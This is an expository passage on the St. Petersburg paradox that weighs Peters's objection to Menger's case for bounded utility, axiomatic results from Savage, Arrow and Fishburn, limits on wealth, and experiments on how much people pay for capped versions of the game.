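Most later surveys treat Menger's result as established and do not discuss Peters's objection. In *The Petersburg Paradox* (2012), Seidl maintains that only bounded utility functions avoid the paradox, and that the proposed solutions are disguised attempts to supply a missing behavioural justification for the bound. He treats utility as a function of the winnings and organises the subject around d'Alembert's ratio test, which checks whether an infinite sum is finite by comparing each term with the one before. His *The St. Petersburg Paradox at 300* (2013) uses the same test. Seidl is therefore testing whether the winnings have a finite expected utility, which is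 a question about f* and not about what a buyer would pay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also accepts Menger's result, and its bibliography includes neither Peters nor Varma. The same is true of *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution* (Mattalia 2025), where Mattalia writes that the paradox can be avoided if and only if utility is bounded. The prizes in his proof are e^(2^i), so the game is Peters's game C, not the one Menger described, and the proof includes neither the player's wealth nor a ticket price. Mattalia also asked 1,465 students in Turin what they would pay to play the original game, and the average answer was €5.08. This is evidence about f and, for the original game, almost equally good evidence about f*, but it cannot show what people would accept in place of Menger's game.

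These authors restate Menger's argument without answering Peters. The citation service CitEc lists five works that cite Peters's *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), and Varma's paper and Seidl's two surveys are not among them. One of the five, *Bounded, Sigmoid Utility for Insurance Applications* (2017), by Gao and Powers, applies Menger's argument to losses. People facing a loss of infinite expected size would not agree to pay an arbitrarily large insurance premium, so Gao and Powers infer that utility must have a lower bound as wealth falls towards minus infinity. Their version is explicitly about a price. They acknowledge that the argument rests on how people actually behave and so does not show that the bound is logically necessary, and they use the two-envelope paradox to argue that it is.

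## Whether the correction saves unbounded utility

If Menger's argument concerns the price of a ticket, as Peters assumed, then Peters is right that a player with logarithmic utility will refuse some finite prices. Whether this is enough to save logarithmic utility depends on what a solution to the paradox must achieve, and Peters and Menger had different standards.

### Two standards for a solution

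Peters judged each rule both mathematically and behaviourally. A rule resolves a game mathematically if there is some finite price at which the player should refuse to buy, and behaviourally if that price is close to what people would pay. The logarithm resolves the original St. Petersburg game in both senses. Menger's standard was behavioural and required more than a finite price, because he assumed that normal people will not risk even a substantial part of their wealth.

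Peters gave no figures for game C, his milder version of Menger's game, but his two rules for the logarithm can be applied to it. Suppose a player with $100,000 can buy a ticket for $99,999.99, with a seven-eighths chance of getting back less than $3,000. Under Bernoulli's stake rule, paying lowers log utility by 16.1 units, and the expected gain exceeds this loss if the game allows 21 tosses. Under the net-utility rule, 12 tosses are enough. The player should therefore buy under both rules, so the logarithm meets Peters's mathematical standard but not Menger's.

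Peters thought the stake rule also fits people's behaviour in Menger's game, because real people may be unable to borrow or unwilling to pay more than they own. He said the rule resolves game C in the same way. But a person who refuses to pay more than $100,000 for game C may also refuse to pay $99,999.99, or even $50,000.

Peters was more cautious about the net-utility rule, which he interpreted as a long-run growth rate. He wrote that in Menger's game and game C, real people would be "ill-advised to take this criterion literally". The growth rate has practical meaning only if the player can repeat equivalent games very often, whereas a game like Menger's would be a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. For a single opportunity, he thought, mathematics must "admit defeat in the face of a moral decision".

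The player would have to repeat the game many times. Suppose the player could buy game C repeatedly on the same terms relative to current wealth. If the first heads comes on toss n, a round changes the logarithm of wealth by about 2^n − 11.5. The logarithm of wealth therefore behaves like the winnings from a St. Petersburg game with doubled prizes and a ticket price of 11.5. Neugebauer cites William Feller's 1945 result that the fair price per game rises with the logarithm of the number of games. By Feller's formula, 11.5 becomes a fair price at about 2,900 rounds. After ten typical rounds, the player would have far less than a cent.

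Peters could reply that bad advice about a game offered once does not count against a rule for repeated games. That is a reasonable defence of the growth rate, but it would work equally well if Menger had included the ticket price. It does not defend the view Menger was criticising, which was Bernoulli's view that the logarithm measures how useful money is. The usefulness of a prize does not depend on whether the player will be offered the game again.

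### Unbounded functions other than the logarithm

Peters's correction relies on the logarithm falling to minus infinity as wealth falls to zero. Many unbounded functions, including Cramer's square root, do not do this. Peters and Gell-Mann mention the square root but do not test their objection on it.

Suppose a player has $10,000 and their utility is the square root of their wealth. A game pays 4^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. Paying the entire $10,000 to play lowers utility from 100 to 0, a loss of 100. The player then has only the prize, so each possible outcome adds (1/2)^n · 2^n = 1 to expected utility. Buying the ticket is better than keeping the money under the net-utility rule if the game allows 101 tosses, and under the stake rule if it allows 107. Yet the sixth prize is only $4,096, so the player gets back less than the ticket price 63 times in 64.

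The same reasoning applies to any unbounded function U with a finite value at zero wealth. Paying everything lowers utility by the finite amount U(W) − U(0), and Menger's method produces a game with a larger expected gain in utility. The player should then pay all they have, and only the inability to borrow prevents a higher price.

A small change to the logarithm has the same effect. For someone with $100,000, ln(1 + w) differs from ln(w) by only 0.00001, but ln(1 + w) is zero when wealth is zero. A player with this utility function should pay all $100,000 for game C, whereas a player with Bernoulli's logarithm should, under the stake rule, pay any price that leaves at least a cent. Both choices contradict Menger's premise about normal people.

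The correction also does not save utility proportional to money, which Peters and Gell-Mann also wanted to keep, since they accept that it sets no upper limit on the price. Peters's conclusion that Menger's rejection of unbounded utility is "mathematically unfounded" is therefore too broad. The correction applies only to functions with neither an upper nor a lower limit.

### An argument without a ticket price

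There is another argument for bounded utility that does not involve buying anything. Suppose that a gamble G has infinite expected utility, and that a player will receive it free with probability p and otherwise keep their present wealth W. The expected utility is

p · ∞ + (1 − p) · U(W) = ∞

for every p above zero. A player with logarithmic utility should therefore prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing Menger's game to a certain billion dollars.

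This conflicts with the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be one dollar, B two dollars and C Menger's game. A lottery with any chance of C is better than B, and a lottery with no chance of C is just A, which is worse than B, so no lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Anyone who accepts the axiom for all gambles, including Menger's, must therefore accept an upper limit on utility.

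The Encyclopedia says that the axioms of Frank Ramsey, of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and of Leonard Savage all imply bounded utility. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms imply this only if they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, because a gamble with finitely many outcomes, each of finite utility, always has a finite expected utility.

Savage's axioms, published in 1954, derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage had not intended to limit utility. Savage and Peter Fishburn later found that the axioms require utility to be bounded, and Savage added a footnote about this to the second edition of his book in 1972. In 1971, Arrow found the same for a similar set of axioms.

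Peters relied on the logarithm giving zero wealth a utility of minus infinity. Arrow's lower bound, which according to Neugebauer is also needed for a complete ordering of gambles, would rule this out. If zero wealth has a utility of minus infinity, a player with $100,000 should prefer being left with one cent for certain to taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything. Even if bankruptcy is permanent, as Peters and Gell-Mann assume, people who start businesses accept much larger chances of it.

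### Excluding the games

Anyone who wants to keep unbounded utility can instead exclude games such as Menger's from the theory. Ryan and Arrow discussed restrictions of this kind in their 1974 exchange. For logarithmic utility, requiring a finite expected payout is enough. Since ln(1 + x) is never greater than x, a free gamble with an expected payout of E gives a player with wealth W an expected utility gain of at most E/W, which is finite whenever E is. The requirement therefore excludes every game of Menger's kind, but it also excludes the original St. Petersburg game, whose expected logarithmic utility is finite.

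Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gave axioms under which every gamble considered has a finite expected utility, even though the utility function need not be bounded. Wakker did the same for Savage's theory by relaxing completeness, the axiom that a person can compare any two courses of action. Other economists had mainly blamed two of Savage's other postulates for forcing utility to be bounded. Wakker's theorem covers gambles whose largest prizes can be cut off at a high enough level with almost no loss of value. It does not cover Menger's game, because the part cut off is always worth an infinite amount.

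Wakker credits Menger with already seeing the underlying problem, and doubts there is any sensible way to rank all gambles of infinite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which pays one unit of utility more than the St. Petersburg game in every outcome. Petrograd is obviously better, but both games have infinite expected utility. Colyvan suggested averaging the differences between the games outcome by outcome, which gives Petrograd an advantage of 1. This method fails for games in which some prizes are themselves tickets to the St. Petersburg game, because the differences can then include both plus and minus infinity.

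Excluding the games also creates a problem. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, whom the Encyclopedia cites, point out that any chance of getting something of infinite value itself has infinite value. If someone offers Menger's game and the player gives even a tiny probability to the offer being honest, accepting has infinite expected utility. To avoid this, the player must treat an honest offer as impossible, or the theory must not apply to the offer.

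Given these results, someone who keeps unbounded utility must exclude Menger's games, leave some gambles unranked or give up continuity, even after Peters's correction. The results do not prove that utility is bounded.

### Limiting wealth instead of utility

Peters and Gell-Mann propose limiting money rather than utility. They cite the mathematician Julian Coolidge's remark that financial wealth is always a finite number. If there is a maximum amount of money, or of anything money can represent, then its utility is finite even if the utility function has no upper limit.

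Capping wealth at M avoids infinite sums, but it gives Menger much of what he wanted. Utility can then never exceed U(M), although this bound comes from the limit on wealth rather than from the player's preferences.

It also still allows some extreme purchases. Suppose that no prize in game C can exceed a quadrillion dollars, which is more than the combined wealth of the world's households. A player with $100,000 and logarithmic utility would then value a free ticket at about $420,000, which is not absurd, but under the net-utility rule the same player would pay about $85,000 for a ticket. A limit on wealth makes the value of the game finite but does not satisfy Menger's premise.

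Robert Aumann, an economist and game theorist, argued in 1977 that the prizes need not be money or goods. His examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include entering a monastery, climbing a mountain and doing research that might have spectacular results. The Encyclopedia adds days in heaven, which need not become less valuable as their number grows. A limit on money therefore need not limit utility. But Aumann's examples do not establish that experiences can be good enough to supply every prize in Menger's game, and someone who thinks utility is bounded would deny that they can.

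### How low the limit must be

A very high limit on utility barely changes what a player should choose. Suppose a player with $100,000 and logarithmic utility can choose between a certain $1 billion and a free play of game C, capped at 14 tosses and paying nothing if none is heads. The billion adds 9.21 to log utility, and the game adds an expected 9.57, so the player should turn down the billion, as in the uncapped game.

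No outcome of this game has a log utility above 16,384. A utility function that follows the logarithm up to that value and is constant above it is bounded, but leads to the same choice. The continuity argument requires only that utility have some limit, so it would allow this function. Menger's premise requires a much lower limit. For the player to refuse to pay half of their $100,000 for game C, utility would have to stop rising at about $16 million or less. Cramer coincidentally proposed a ceiling of about the same number of ducats. Many people would doubt that a second $16 million is worth nothing to someone who already has the first.

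Shapley (1976), in *Lotteries and Menus*, argued that the St. Petersburg paradox and the question of unbounded utility are separate issues. Utility proportional to money can still look absurd when the prizes in the St. Petersburg game are limited, because "unbelievably large, but mathematically bounded" utilities are enough. The logical problem with unbounded utility can also arise without a lottery, when a person chooses from a menu. In Shapley's game "Blank Check", a person may write any finite sum on a cheque. If they always prefer more money, there is no best sum to write.

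In an earlier paper, *The Petersburg Paradox – A Con Game?* (1972), Shapley had offered a simpler reason for refusing to play, namely that no rational person would believe the promise to pay. If this is why people refuse, their refusal is not evidence about the utility of enormous prizes. But the logical problem remains, because the expected utility is still infinite unless the player is certain that the promise is false.

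### Ignoring small probabilities

People might also refuse because they ignore unlikely outcomes, as Menger partly believed. Neugebauer tested this with St. Petersburg games that had a maximum payout. In one study, two student researchers asked each of 361 people, mostly students, at a university restaurant in Hannover what they would pay to play one version of the game. The expected payouts in the table follow from the prizes.

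| Maximum payout | Expected payout | Median offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €2.63 | €1 | €1.39 |
| €16 | €3.00 | €2 | €2.58 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €3 | €3.56 |
| €50 | €3.78 | €3 | €3.17 |
| €100 | €4.28 | €3 | €4.82 |
| €1,000 | €5.98 | €3 | €5.91 |

The median offer stopped rising once the maximum reached €32. Neugebauer concluded that people ignore probabilities below 1/32, because the alternative explanation, that they would enjoy €32 as much as unlimited wealth, is not believable. The average offer is evidence against this conclusion, since it kept rising roughly in line with the expected payout. But a few very large offers raised the averages, and the people who said they would pay €50 or €100 then declined to buy a ticket for €5.

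An experiment in Granada gave similar results. Neugebauer's colleagues there auctioned tickets to 232 students, and the winning bidders paid with their own money. The median bid was €1.10 for a maximum payout of €16, and between €1.50 and €2.00 for maximums from €32 to €1,024. Neugebauer found no significant differences among the games with the larger maximums.

These experiments make it harder to infer bounded utility from people's caution, because the students' bids stopped rising at sums far too small to satisfy anyone. But the largest prize in either study was about €1,000, and people regularly buy lottery tickets with much smaller chances of winning millions. A cut-off of 1/32 is therefore unlikely to hold for prizes like Menger's.

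Ignoring small probabilities is also hard to defend as a rule for rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so a fixed cut-off would mean ignoring all of them. Nicholas Smith has defended a cut-off that can vary from one decision to another, arguing that rationality cannot require infinite precision. But this only permits people to ignore small probabilities, so someone who counts them could still pay a fortune for the game without being irrational by Smith's standard.

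Neugebauer's cut-off would not be enough to satisfy Menger's premise either. Suppose a player with $100,000 and logarithmic utility treats every toss after the fifth as paying nothing. Under the net-utility rule, the player would still pay about $64,000 for game C, because it offers a 1/16 chance of $8.9 million and a 1/32 chance of $79 trillion.
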